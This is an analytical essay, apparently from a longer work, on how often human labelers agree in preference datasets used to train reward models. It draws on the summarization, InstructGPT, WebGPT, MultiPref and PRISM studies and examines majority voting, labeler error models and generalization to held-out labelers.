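Suppose that a fifth of all label pairs were of this kind. This share is only an assumption for the sake of the example. Those pairs would contribute half of 20%, or 10 percentage points, to the reported 73%. The other 63 points would have to come from the remaining 80% of pairs, and 63 divided by 80 is about 79%. In general, if $R$ is the reported rate and $q$ is the share of pairs with one neutral label, the rate without those pairs is

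$$A = \frac{R - 0.5q}{1 - q}$$

The result is about 76% when $q$ is 10% and about 83% when $q$ is 30%. If a neutral label against a definite choice counted as a disagreement, the 73% would become 63% when $q$ is 20%. With $q$ at 20%, the same labels could therefore give 63%, 73% or 79%, depending on how neutral labels are counted.

Even the 79% may not be quite comparable with the 2020 rates, because Stiennon and colleagues excluded every comparison on which either person was indifferent, while the calculation above counts pairs in which both labelers were neutral as agreement. If these pairs made up another 5% of the total, the agreement rate on definite choices would be 58/75, or about 77%. On these assumptions, WebGPT's labelers agreed somewhat more often than the summarization labelers when both had a preference, although the published rates are nearly identical. The detailed procedure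 may have helped after all, or the labelers may have used the neutral option for the hardest cases.

Counting a neutral label as half an agreement is reasonable. A labeler who saw no difference but had to choose would presumably pick each answer about half the time, and so would match someone with a definite preference about half the time. WebGPT also treated ties as a 50% chance of either answer being preferred when training its reward model, while InstructGPT dropped them. If a project drops ties, the agreement rate on definite choices better describes the labels its model learns from, but it doesn't show how often labelers saw no difference.

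A tie can also mean that the task does not make clear which output is better. OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluations of InstructGPT covered outputs that were equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. Labelers were to give the lower rank to the output more likely to harm the user, and to mark a tie if the task did not make clear which one that was. Excluding ties would remove some of the comparisons that the researchers knew the instructions might not resolve.

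### Agreement in newer datasets

Agreement rates from 2025 and 2026 are similar. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. *TaP* (2025), which compares responses from two different language models, reports nearly 80% agreement between people on a sample of 300 prompts.

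These two figures are close to InstructGPT's 72.6% and the book project's rate of nearly 80%, so there is no sign that agreement has risen or fallen. But the experts of 2026 have a different job from the contractors of 2021. They compare long reports from far stronger models, whose faults are often harder to find. Labeling could easily have improved while the agreement rate stayed similar, because the comparisons have become harder.

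In the 2026 dataset, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If people chose each side about equally often, these values correspond to agreement rates from about 75% for law down to 67% for the arts. This pattern fits the idea that some subjects have fewer shared standards, although the experts may also have known more about some subjects than others. General carelessness would not produce it, since experts have no reason to pay less attention to the arts.

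*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels. Its own model chose the preferred report 65.68% of the time, and the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. Whether 71.4% is a true limit depends on why the experts disagreed. If some pairs had a clear winner and the experts chose at random on the rest, no model could do better than 71.4%.

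If every pair had a better report and the experts made independent errors, each expert would be right about 83% of the time. A model that always found the better report would then match a single expert about 83% of the time and the majority of three experts 92% of the time. The model's 65.68% would be far below what was possible, and most of its mismatches with the experts' labels would be the model's mistakes rather than the experts'. The differences between subjects make some ambiguity likely, but they don't show that every contested pair was a toss-up, which the lower limit requires.

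## What averaging several labels gained

Collecting several labels for the same comparison should help if labelers disagree because of random errors, but not if they disagree because neither output is better. The 2020 summarization project labeled some comparisons several times, which makes it possible to measure the gain.

### The measured gain

In the part of the training data with enough repeated labels, Stiennon and colleagues found that single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the majority label of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The paper gives no error margin for either figure.

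An appendix gives a second result, for pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised model. Single labelers agreed with a researcher 77.7% ± 2.1% of the time, and ensembles, which combine the choices of at least three labelers, did so 84.4% ± 3.3% of the time. The 6.7-point gain is about 1.7 times its standard error if the two rates are independent, but they probably aren't, because they share researchers and comparisons.

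Both results show gains of similar size. Because the labelers had trained on the researchers' choices, these gains show only that a group reproduced the researchers' standard better than one person did.

### Predictions from independent errors and from coin flips

Suppose every comparison has a right answer and people make independent errors. An agreement rate of 72% then means that each person, whether labeler or researcher, is right with probability $a \approx 0.83$. A majority of three is right when all three people are right or exactly two are:

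$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a) \approx 0.92$$

The researcher is also wrong 17% of the time in this model. The majority label and the researcher agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on about 78% of comparisons (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17). More labels could not raise this above 83%, because even a perfect label would disagree with the researcher whenever the researcher was wrong.

Now suppose 44% of comparisons are clear to everyone and people effectively flip a coin on the other 56%, which also gives 72% agreement. The majority of three coin flips is just as random as one flip, so the majority label still agrees with a researcher 72% of the time.

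The observed 77% is much closer to the first prediction. Stiennon and colleagues made neither calculation, and their figures can't determine how many comparisons were toss-ups, because the estimate changes sharply with how often the majority label agreed with the researchers. At the observed 77%, the figures exactly fit a mixture in which 19% of comparisons are toss-ups and people are right 87% of the time on the rest. At 76%, the same calculation would give 31% toss-ups, and at 78% it would give 3%.

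The appendix also reports how often one labeler matched an ensemble of the others, which allows a test without researchers. The last column below is calculated from the second, assuming that all disagreement is independent error, that every comparison is equally hard and that the ensemble has exactly three people. Under the coin-flip model, the ensemble would do no better than a single labeler.

| Comparisons | Two labelers | One labeler and an ensemble | Predicted from independent error |
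|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 68.6% ± 1.7% | 74.4% ± 2.0% | 74.4% |
| 6.7B supervised model | 70.8% ± 2.6% | 73.1% ± 2.9% | 76.9% |
| 6.7B model trained with feedback | 60.4% ± 5.9% | 66.0% ± 7.6% | 64.5% |
| News summaries, 6.7B supervised model | 66.9% ± 4.3% | 74.5% ± 6.8% | 72.5% |

The first row matches the prediction almost exactly, and the ensemble did better than a single labeler in all four rows, but only the first gain is clearly larger than its uncertainty. The second row falls between the two models, and the last two have margins wide enough to fit either. Larger ensembles would also raise the predictions slightly. The data are evidence against a pure mixture of obvious pairs and coin flips, but some of the comparisons could easily have been coin flips.

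### Why a gain does not identify the cause

The gain from averaging depends on how people split, whatever the reason for the split. Let $p$ be the share of people who would choose the more popular of two summaries, and let $v = 2p - 1$. If the person they are trying to match comes from the same population, using three labels instead of one raises agreement by

$$\frac{v^2(1-v^2)}{4}$$

This gain is zero when everyone agrees or when people split evenly. It peaks at 6.25 percentage points, when about 85% of people choose one side.

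| Share choosing the more popular summary | Two people agree | Majority of three agrees with another person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| 83% | 71.8% | 77.9% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 94.3% |

The observed gain of five points is close to the maximum. If researchers and labelers split in similar ways, many comparisons must have had a clear favorite that a substantial minority rejected. People in that minority may have made a mistake or wanted something else from a summary.

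Suppose summary A covers more of a post and summary B is easier to read. If 83% of people consistently care more about coverage and the rest care more about readability, the pooled labels will look exactly like those from a population in which everyone prefers A but errs 17% of the time. Collecting more labels per comparison doesn't change this. A model trained on the majority label would give everyone the summary they prefer if the disagreement came from errors, but would give 17% of people the summary they like less if it came from different preferences.

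Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use a model of labelers that makes this problem explicit. With probability $\eta$ a labeler judges a comparison carefully and otherwise flips a coin. A careful labeler's choice is a random draw from the population's preferences, so the labeler chooses A with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $p$ is now the share of the population that prefers A. If all labelers are careful and 83% of the population prefers A, the result is 0.83. If the whole population prefers A but labelers are careful only 66% of the time, the result is also 0.83. Liu and colleagues argue that preference data typically have no "true label" because people may legitimately prefer different outputs. They therefore propose checking labelers against their own earlier answers to the same comparisons, which can separate a steady minority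 taste from a careless mistake.

The majority label discards this distinction. Majority voting is nevertheless the standard way to combine several people's labels for reward models, according to Zhang and colleagues. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), earlier work left open what a majority label measures when several responses are acceptable.

### The jury theorem and its conditions

The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If each member independently has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half, a larger group is more likely to choose correctly, and the likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows. With people who are right 83% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 92% of the time, and among five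 about 96%.

A simple majority vote needs at least three labelers to be more accurate than one. When two labelers disagree, the vote is tied, and breaking ties at random makes the result no more accurate than one person's answer. In a corpus that *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines, two experts label each item and disagree 50.1% of the time, so the tie-breaking rule decides about half of the supposed majority labels.

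Independence is hard to ensure even if nobody sees anyone else's vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes people who don't influence one another from people whose errors are statistically independent. Shared evidence, concepts and working conditions can lead people to make the same mistake. OpenAI's labelers read the same posts, followed the same instructions and learned from the same researchers, and they could discuss difficult comparisons in a chat room.

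One response is to consider each kind of comparison separately, which holds these common influences fixed and makes the remaining errors closer to independent. But on some kinds of comparison, most people will be wrong. If each labeler has a 40% chance of being right on a certain kind of pair, the majority of three is right 35% of the time, and adding more labels lowers that further. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Averaging labels can therefore improve accuracy overall while reducing it on some comparisons.

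The theorem also requires a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. For the 2020 project, that answer was supposed to be the researchers' judgment. That standard works for a single researcher but is incomplete for a team whose members choose different summaries on about a quarter of the pairs.

### A consistency check on the agreement rates

We can use the published rates to test whether people judge independently, without assuming that any comparison has a right answer. For each comparison, let $r$ be the share of researchers who choose A minus the share who choose B, and let $l$ be the same difference for labelers. If people judge independently, two randomly chosen researchers agree on that comparison with probability $(1+r^2)/2$, two labelers with probability $(1+l^2)/2$, and a researcher and a labeler with probability $(1+rl)/2$.

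Write $RR$, $LL$ and $RL$ for the averages of these three probabilities over the same comparisons. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the square of an average product cannot exceed the product of the average squares, then gives

$$(2RL-1)^2 \le (2RR-1)(2LL-1)$$

The rule holds for any mixture of easy pairs, hard pairs and toss-ups, and for large groups whose members have different tastes. The appendix's rates for the 1.3B supervised model are 77.7% for $RL$, 73.4% for $RR$ and 68.6% for $LL$. These rates make the left side 0.31 and the right side 0.17, which breaks the rule. Given those values of $RR$ and $LL$, labelers should have matched researchers at most 71% of the time.

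Stiennon and colleagues did not report this check, and sampling error could explain the failure. The gap is a little over two standard errors if the three rates are independent. Moving each rate by one standard error in the direction that narrows the gap still leaves 0.26 against 0.22. The researchers' agreement with each other has the widest margin, ±4.1 points, so it is the most likely to be far off.

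The rates may also describe different sets of comparisons, and if they do, the inequality doesn't apply. Even if everyone had started with the same list, excluding the comparisons a judge was indifferent about would make the set depend on the judge.

Training labelers to match the researchers doesn't by itself explain why the inequality fails. Training can align the two groups' general standards, but the inequality already allows for perfect alignment. A violation would require something more specific, such as labelers knowing or having discussed the researchers' answers to the same comparisons.

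Another possible explanation is that the team of researchers was very small, since the inequality treats them as random draws from a large group. Suppose there were two researchers, each perfectly consistent, who disagreed on 26.6% of pairs because they wanted different things from a summary. Suppose also that labelers chose the agreed summary 86% of the time when the two researchers agreed and split evenly when they didn't. Two labelers would then agree 68.6% of the time, exactly as observed, and a labeler would match a researcher 76.1% of the time, which is within one standard error of the observed 77.7%. With three researchers, the highest possible match is about 74.5%, so this explanation quickly weakens as the team grows.

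The ensemble result raises the same difficulty. If researchers were independent draws from a large group and agreed with each other 73.4% of the time, nothing could predict an individual researcher's choice more than about 84% of the time, and reaching that limit would require researchers to split about 84 to 16 on every comparison. The ensembles reached 84.4%. Under the mixture of clear pairs and coin flips, the limit would be 73.4%, about two standard errors below the observed figure. Two researchers with fixed but different standards would raise the limit to 87%, since a predictor could match both when they agreed and one when they didn't. Stable differences within the research team therefore fit these numbers better than coin flips do, but a few unlucky samples could have produced the same pattern.

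### Weighting labelers by their errors

Majority voting gives careful and careless labelers equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed an alternative for patient records, where doctors might record different answers and nobody knew the true one. Their method estimates each person's error rates and the true answers together. It gives more weight to people whose answers fit the estimated truth, updates the estimates, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

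The model assumes that each item has one true category and that, given that category, people err independently. Each person can have a different error rate for each category. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the model's answer differs from the majority vote. Two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The first two put 40% and 30% of category 2 items in category 1, while the third puts 10% of category 1 items in category 2. Only 20% of all items belong to category 1. The model therefore gives category 1 an 11% chance of being correct, despite its two votes.

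For comparisons of summaries, the categories would be "the first summary is better" and "the second summary is better", which should be about equally common if the summaries are shown in random order. In that case, with the same error rates, the first option's chance of being correct rises to 34%, so the model's label would still differ from the majority's.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to labels for the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 crowdworkers labeling each item. For most items it assigned a label with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. A combined label can therefore be reliable even when agreement between two people is low. But the certainty depends on the model's assumption that each item has a true label, which is more plausible when labelers choose from a list of dictionary senses than when they choose between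 two decent summaries.

The assumption causes trouble when labelers have different standards. In a group that prefers coverage, a labeler who always prefers brevity will appear to get those comparisons wrong. If the labeler consistently chooses the opposite of what the group chooses, the model will use those choices as evidence for the group's answer, because someone who is reliably wrong is as informative as someone who is reliably right. This makes sense when a labeler has misdiagnosed a case, but not when labelers differ in taste.

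The method also needs many labels from identifiable people. Liu and colleagues calculated how many comparisons an expert would have to check to tell whether a labeler was working carefully. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, a reasonable test required 100 to 500 comparisons per labeler, since most of the pairs were close. The 2020 project's shared pool of comparisons could support such estimates, but many preference datasets can't. *Whose Gold?* notes that HelpSteer2, for example, contains combined scores with no record of who gave them.

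### More labels or more comparisons

Although averaging helped, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible. Three labels on one pair cost about as much as one label on each of three pairs. The second option gives the reward model noisier labels but more posts and summaries to learn from.

Later theory gives this choice some support. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) compare a model trained on every label with one trained only on majority labels. They assume that all labelers follow the same underlying rule and differ only in their noise. If the model describes that noise correctly and each example has $m$ labels, the variance of the learned rule falls in proportion to $1/m$ when training uses every label, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ when it uses majority labels.

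For a fixed number of labels, these rates favor labeling more comparisons once each. Taking three labels per comparison and keeping only the majority would give about $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.7, times the variance of using single labels on three times as many comparisons. This is a rough guide, because the formulas describe the behavior of simple linear models as $m$ grows. The disadvantage of majority labels also shrinks as labels get noisier, and summary comparisons are noisy.

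Majority labels have an advantage when the assumptions about noise are wrong, for instance because some labelers are much less reliable than assumed. Cheng and colleagues find that in this case, extra labels per example stop reducing the variance of a model trained on every label, while a model trained on majority labels keeps improving, though at its slower rate. Their result does not cover labelers who follow different rules, because they assume that all labelers share one.

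Majority labels also exaggerate how strong a preference is. Cheng and colleagues show that a model trained on them learns the probability that a group will choose an option, which is more extreme than the probability that one person will. If 73% of people choose A over B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score difference of about 1. The majority of three labelers would choose A 82% of the time, so a reward model fitted to majority labels would give a difference of about 1.5. Training on the three labels separately would keep the difference at about 1.

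## Generalization to labelers who supplied no training data

InstructGPT's reward model was trained on judgments from about 40 people, but many more would use the language model it helped to train. If the 40 disagreed mainly through random error around a shared standard, the reward model should predict new labelers' choices about as well as theirs. If it had learned preferences specific to those 40, it should do noticeably worse on new labelers. Ouyang and colleagues tested this first with new labelers and then by dividing the existing ones into groups.

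### InstructGPT's held-out labelers

For the first test, the researchers hired a separate group of labelers through the same two companies, Upwork and Scale AI. This held-out group supplied no training data and took no screening test.

The training labelers, by contrast, were screened with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with the researchers on ranking outputs, 75% agreement on flagging sensitive text, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the responses they wrote to sensitive prompts. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so the researchers also considered which topics and cultural groups candidates said they could judge, and chose a team that covered many areas.

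The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that InstructGPT was not simply overfitting to its training labelers. That is a fair conclusion, but GPT-3 was easy to beat. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to it in 85% ± 3% of direct comparisons. GPT-3 more often failed to attempt the task at all, which people with quite different tastes would notice.

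The held-out labelers also agreed with each other 77.3% ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% ± 1.5% for the training labelers. If both margins are standard errors, the gap is about 2.4 times its own standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and Ouyang and colleagues do not offer an explanation for it.

The two groups may have judged different comparisons. Most training comparisons were between outputs of supervised models, which would tend to be close in quality, while the held-out labelers took part in evaluations that included GPT-3. If two labelers each prefer the same model's output 85% of the time, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of comparisons.

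The researchers had also changed the instructions, asking labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If the held-out labelers learned only the final version, they had one standard to apply, while the training labelers had to unlearn an earlier one. Screening may even have lowered agreement, because the researchers wanted people who knew about different topics and cultural groups, who won't necessarily prefer the same outputs.

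Another possibility is that unscreened labelers relied more on an easy cue, such as length, which would raise their agreement without making them better judges. The most helpful figure would be the rate at which held-out labelers agreed with training labelers, or with researchers, on the same comparisons, but Ouyang and colleagues do not report it. Without it, the 77.3% shows only that the held-out labelers were fairly consistent among themselves.

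### The test with five groups of labelers

For the second test, the researchers divided the training labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data. They trained a reward model on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had left out each group once. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% ± 0.4% of choices by labelers in the groups they had learned from and 69.6% ± 0.9% of choices by labelers in the held-out group. (An appendix swaps the labels on these two figures, apparently by mistake.)

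This test is better evidence than the win rates because it scores the reward models on individual comparisons. The drop of 2.8 points is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably real, though small. On the held-out group, the reward models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing. But every labeler in the test had passed the same screening and worked with the same researchers, so it doesn't show whether the result holds for people outside that pool.

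A small drop in accuracy also doesn't show that the labelers shared a standard. Suppose that 70% of the labelers in every group always prefer the more detailed answer and 30% always prefer the briefer one. The labeler's identity isn't an input to the reward model, so the model learns to score detailed answers higher. It then correctly predicts 70% of choices in both the training groups and the held-out group. Accuracy doesn't drop, even though every error comes from a stable difference between labelers.

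The drop therefore measures how far a group's average taste differs from the average of the other four. Groups drawn from one pool of labelers tend to have similar averages, even if the individuals differ a lot. Some of the 2.8 points may not reflect taste, since the groups may have worked on different prompts or on outputs from different stages of the project. With about eight people in a typical group, one prolific labeler with unusual preferences could also have had a visible effect.

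OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the models, draws a suitably modest conclusion from both tests, that the models had not "solely overfit" to their training labelers. It calls for more work on broader groups and on inputs where people disagree.

### WebGPT's new contractors

OpenAI had taken a related step shortly before with WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues worried that the detailed criteria their regular labelers followed might not match what ordinary readers want. For one evaluation, they hired new contractors unfamiliar with the instructions to compare WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers to the same questions.

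Under the new one-page instructions, contractors judged which answer was more accurate, using a search engine where necessary, which was easier to follow, and which would be more helpful to the person who asked. The researchers removed all citations from WebGPT's answers, since Reddit answers rarely have any. With ties counted as half a win, the contractors preferred the best WebGPT model's answers over the Reddit answers 69% of the time.

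This result shows that WebGPT's appeal did not depend on visible references, or on readers who had learned OpenAI's criteria. It doesn't show how well the learned preferences carried over to new labelers, because the researchers also changed the instructions, the format and the answers WebGPT was compared with. In the other main evaluation, labelers using the detailed procedure preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time over answers that people had written with the same browsing tool. The 69% figure may be higher only because the Reddit answers were easier to beat. To isolate the effect of the labelers, both groups would have had to judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions.

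Nakano and colleagues considered the 69% less meaningful than the 56% because accuracy is hard to judge without references, and minimal instructions make it hard to know which criteria decided a choice. The answers still differed in style, so the comparison was not fully blind. Many of the Reddit questions had only a few low-effort answers, and people on the forum often want an original, simplified explanation, which the researchers had not meant to reward. These objections point to a trade-off, since detailed instructions make choices easier to interpret but also make labelers less like the readers a model will serve.

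### Why equal win rates can hide disagreement

The held-out labelers and the Reddit evaluation both produced win rates, meaning the share of comparisons that a model wins. Two groups can report the same win rate while disagreeing about most of the individual comparisons. For example, if two groups judge the same ten pairs of outputs from models X and Y, one group could prefer X in only the first five pairs and the other in only the last five. Both groups would report a 50% win rate for X despite disagreeing on all ten pairs.

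| Pairs | First group prefers | Second group prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | X | Y |
| 4 to 7 | X | X |
| 8 to 10 | Y | X |

Each group prefers X on seven of the ten pairs, so X has a 70% win rate and ranks first in both groups. But the groups disagree on six pairs, more than the five expected from random guessing. A reward model that perfectly learned the first group's choices would get those six wrong when predicting the second group's.

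In general, if both groups prefer X on a share $w$ of the pairs, and $w$ is at least one half, the share on which they disagree can be anywhere from zero to

$$2(1-w)$$

If training and held-out labelers both prefer one model's outputs in 85% of pairs, the two groups can disagree on at most 30% of pairs. InstructGPT's lopsided win over GPT-3 therefore rules out wholesale disagreement between the groups on those pairs. But during reinforcement learning, a reward model mostly has to tell apart outputs from the same model. If neither output is more likely to be the better one, any group's win rate is 50%, so the two groups could disagree on every pair and still have the same win rate.

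### Crowdworkers and experts on the same comparisons

*Whose Gold?*, published in August 2026, measures how often this kind of hidden disagreement occurs in practice. Its main dataset is MultiPref, with 10,461 comparisons of outputs from six models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field. The other dataset, MT-Bench, has a different task and a different set of six models. The benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited judged some of the same items.

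The main analysis keeps only comparisons on which each group was unanimous, to avoid choosing a tie-breaking rule. It treats "tie" as a third label, so two groups can give different labels without picking opposite winners.

| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Crowdworkers and experts | Benchmark authors and recruited experts |
| Comparisons with both groups unanimous | 2,885 | 246 |
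| Groups gave different labels | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Groups named opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models that changed rank | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The two groups ranked the models identically on both datasets, although they picked opposite winners in about one in eleven comparisons. Reversals in favor of a model largely cancelled those against it. On MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed a model's win rate by at most 2.8 points.

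The identical rankings were partly luck. Two neighboring models on MultiPref were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping ranks. When *Whose Gold?* redrew the comparisons at random many times, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the draws. The estimated chance of such a change rises to 86% for ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, and to 99.97% for twenty. These larger estimates assume that each model's win rate shifts independently, which is hard to check with six models. InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 was many times larger than these shifts, so a change of labelers was unlikely to overturn it.

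The reversal rate depends on how it is calculated. The unanimous groups contradicted each other on about 265 MultiPref comparisons, or 9.2% of the 2,885 but only 2.5% of the whole dataset. Under the tie-breaking rule that *Whose Gold?* used for its ranking, the groups reversed the winner on 29.8% of all comparisons, but many of those winners must have come from the rule because the experts split so often.

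It is also unclear how much of the disagreement reflects different standards. *Whose Gold?* has no comparison between two groups of the same kind, and random error would produce some reversals even there. Suppose that all four people come from one population, every comparison has a right answer, nobody calls a tie, and each person independently finds the answer 82% of the time. Two people then agree about 70% of the time, which is typical of preference data. When a pair of people is unanimous, the chance that it is right is

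$$q = \frac{0.82^2}{0.82^2 + 0.18^2} \approx 0.95$$

and two unanimous pairs name opposite winners with probability $2q(1-q)$, or about 9%. That is almost exactly the observed rate. The MultiPref result establishes that hiring different people changes many of the labels, but two groups of crowdworkers might have differed by nearly as much.

Some evidence hints that the groups really differ. In *Whose Gold?*, three language models judged a sample of the comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. The experts may have applied standards that the models' judgments did not reflect. They may also have been less consistent, which would make their majority harder to match.

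In MultiPref, the crowdworkers' and experts' majority labels differed about half of the time, whether the two models were closely matched overall (48.1%) or far apart (51.4%). This result also fits poorly with the idea that people disagree mainly on close pairs. In the 2020 summarization project, by contrast, agreement fell as the summaries got closer in quality. But a model's average quality may be a poor guide to the quality of a particular output, and tie-breaking probably obscures any pattern in the MultiPref figures.

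### Evidence from more varied populations

Larger differences might appear among people who have less in common than two groups of paid annotators. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses. The researchers encouraged them to discuss controversial subjects and personal values, and gave them no guidelines on what makes a response good. Each participant rated only their own conversations, so no two people judged the same outputs, and the analysis in *Whose Gold?* can't be repeated on PRISM.

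PRISM can be used to test whether a model chosen by one group suits another. The researchers drew a sample of participants, picked the model with the sample's highest average rating, and measured how well that model served other people. When the sample came from a single group, such as men, the chosen model tended to suit people outside that group less well. Models chosen by samples of 100 white participants in the US served the population well as a whole but served people who were not white less well. Even the most popular model in the US data was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with up to three others.

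This is transfer between groups at the level of whole models, and part of it may have little to do with the groups' standards. Participants chose their own topics, so a group may favor a model because it handles the subjects that group likes to discuss. Small samples are also unreliable. In the study, even 100 people gave noisy rankings of the top ten models.

A much larger project, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), reduces the noise. It collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in the US and UK. All three researchers work at Prolific, which recruited the participants. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged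 55 and over. *Whose Gold?* predicts such shifts on long leaderboards, where many models are close together. As in PRISM, participants chose their own topics, so the age groups may have tested the models on different things.

The reward-model experiment most similar to InstructGPT's five-group test is in *PEBS* (Raj, 2026). Raj trained a reward model on the choices of 1,113 PRISM participants, and it predicted the choices of 278 others 64.0% of the time, compared with 69.6% for InstructGPT's held-out groups. But Raj doesn't report the model's accuracy on new choices by the original 1,113, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from predicting strangers and how much from predicting anyone's choices on PRISM's topics.

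In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model gains from knowing an individual user's preferences. They brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later for blind conversations with several models. One had trained on everyone's pooled preferences, and another had also learned from each participant's own earlier ratings. Participants liked the personalized model only marginally better than the pooled one. If stable differences between people caused most of the disagreement, one might expect personalization to help more. However, each participant had given only about 45 ratings in the original study, which may be too few to learn a person's taste, and tastes may have changed in two years.

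The researchers also ran the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. The simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking of the models but matched real people's individual judgments far less well than people matched their own.

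## Causes of disagreement: hard comparisons, competing criteria and inconsistent answers

Tests on held-out labelers measure how well learned preferences transfer from one group to another, but they can't show why two people choose differently on the same comparison. Stiennon and colleagues published one disputed comparison in full, with the votes, so readers can see what the labelers were choosing between.

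### Two summaries with different faults

The Reddit post came from a woman whose mother had left when she was 14. She was about to shop for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and worried she would break down over not having a mother and cause offense. She was also struggling to choose her bridal party, because her best friend lived in another state and her sister felt entitled to be maid of honor.

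Summary A said that the writer had doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party could get things done. Summary B said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four labelers chose A and three chose B. Stiennon and colleagues considered A inaccurate, because the writer never explicitly says she has doubts about trying on dresses. They considered B accurate but thought it missed the essence of the post.

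The instructions put essence first and accuracy third, which tends to favor A, but gave no fixed rule for weighing one against the other. A labeler who thought a summary should never misstate the post could reasonably choose B.

The project's more detailed guide for scoring summaries from 1 to 7 left the same question open. A summary with one substantial unsupported statement scored 4 for accuracy, and one that left out an important piece of information scored 4 for coverage. Labelers then gave an overall score, weighing these qualities and any others they felt were important. Models with higher coverage scores tended to have higher overall scores, so labelers probably gave coverage a lot of weight, though averages for whole models can't show what decided a single comparison.

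The four-to-three vote by itself is weak evidence of ambiguity. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the trade-off, from ten comparisons in which each summary had at least 40% of the votes. Even if every comparison had a right answer and each labeler independently found it 80% of the time, seven labelers would split four to three on about 14% of comparisons. Some of those who chose A may also have missed its subtle inaccuracy. The stronger evidence is that each summary has a fault anyone can check against the post, and the instructions don't settle which fault is worse.

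In another case, the researchers suspected labelers of making errors because they preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. The researchers reviewed a sample of 143 comparisons and found that the labelers had good reasons. In 20 of the comparisons, labelers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. Of the 20 human-written summaries they rejected, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. News sites had probably written these summaries as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. Careful labelers can therefore give unexpected labels, and discarding all such labels would lose good data.

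### Agreement after discussion

Researchers on the 2020 project agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, compared with 73% on the main set, which they judged separately. Stiennon and colleagues did not report how many comparisons they discussed, how they chose them, or whether each researcher gave a final answer in private.

One possibility is that discussion corrected errors. In the wedding-dress example, somebody could point out that the writer never says she has doubts about trying on dresses, and a colleague who had missed this might switch to B. The rise in agreement from 73% to 95% doesn't show how much accuracy improved. If independent errors caused all the disagreement, 73% agreement would mean that each researcher was right about 84% of the time. The 95% can't be converted this way, because researchers who have just discussed a comparison no longer judge it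 independently.

The researchers may instead have agreed on a standard during the discussion. Two people who both noticed the inaccuracy in A could still disagree about whether it was worse than the omission in B until they decided how the project would treat such cases. Their answer would then be right only by the standard they had chosen, and another team could have chosen the opposite one.

Agreement would also rise if one researcher deferred to a more senior or persistent colleague, but the deferring researcher's vote would then add no information about which summary was better.

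A standard agreed in discussion should help with later comparisons that raise the same trade-off. The researchers had compared many summaries and discussed their disagreements before writing the instructions, yet they agreed only 73% of the time when they worked separately. Discussion therefore seems to have settled particular cases more than it produced rules for new ones, although agreement might have been lower without it. Correcting errors, deferring to a colleague and compromising on a single case would all fit this pattern. Asking the researchers to judge the same comparisons again in private some weeks later would have helped distinguish deference from error correction, since deference should fade once the colleague is absent, while a corrected misreading should last.

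### Instructions that changed the better answer

Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when collecting InstructGPT's training labels, but in the final evaluations they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, which were what they really cared about. Which of two outputs counted as better could therefore depend on the stage of the project.

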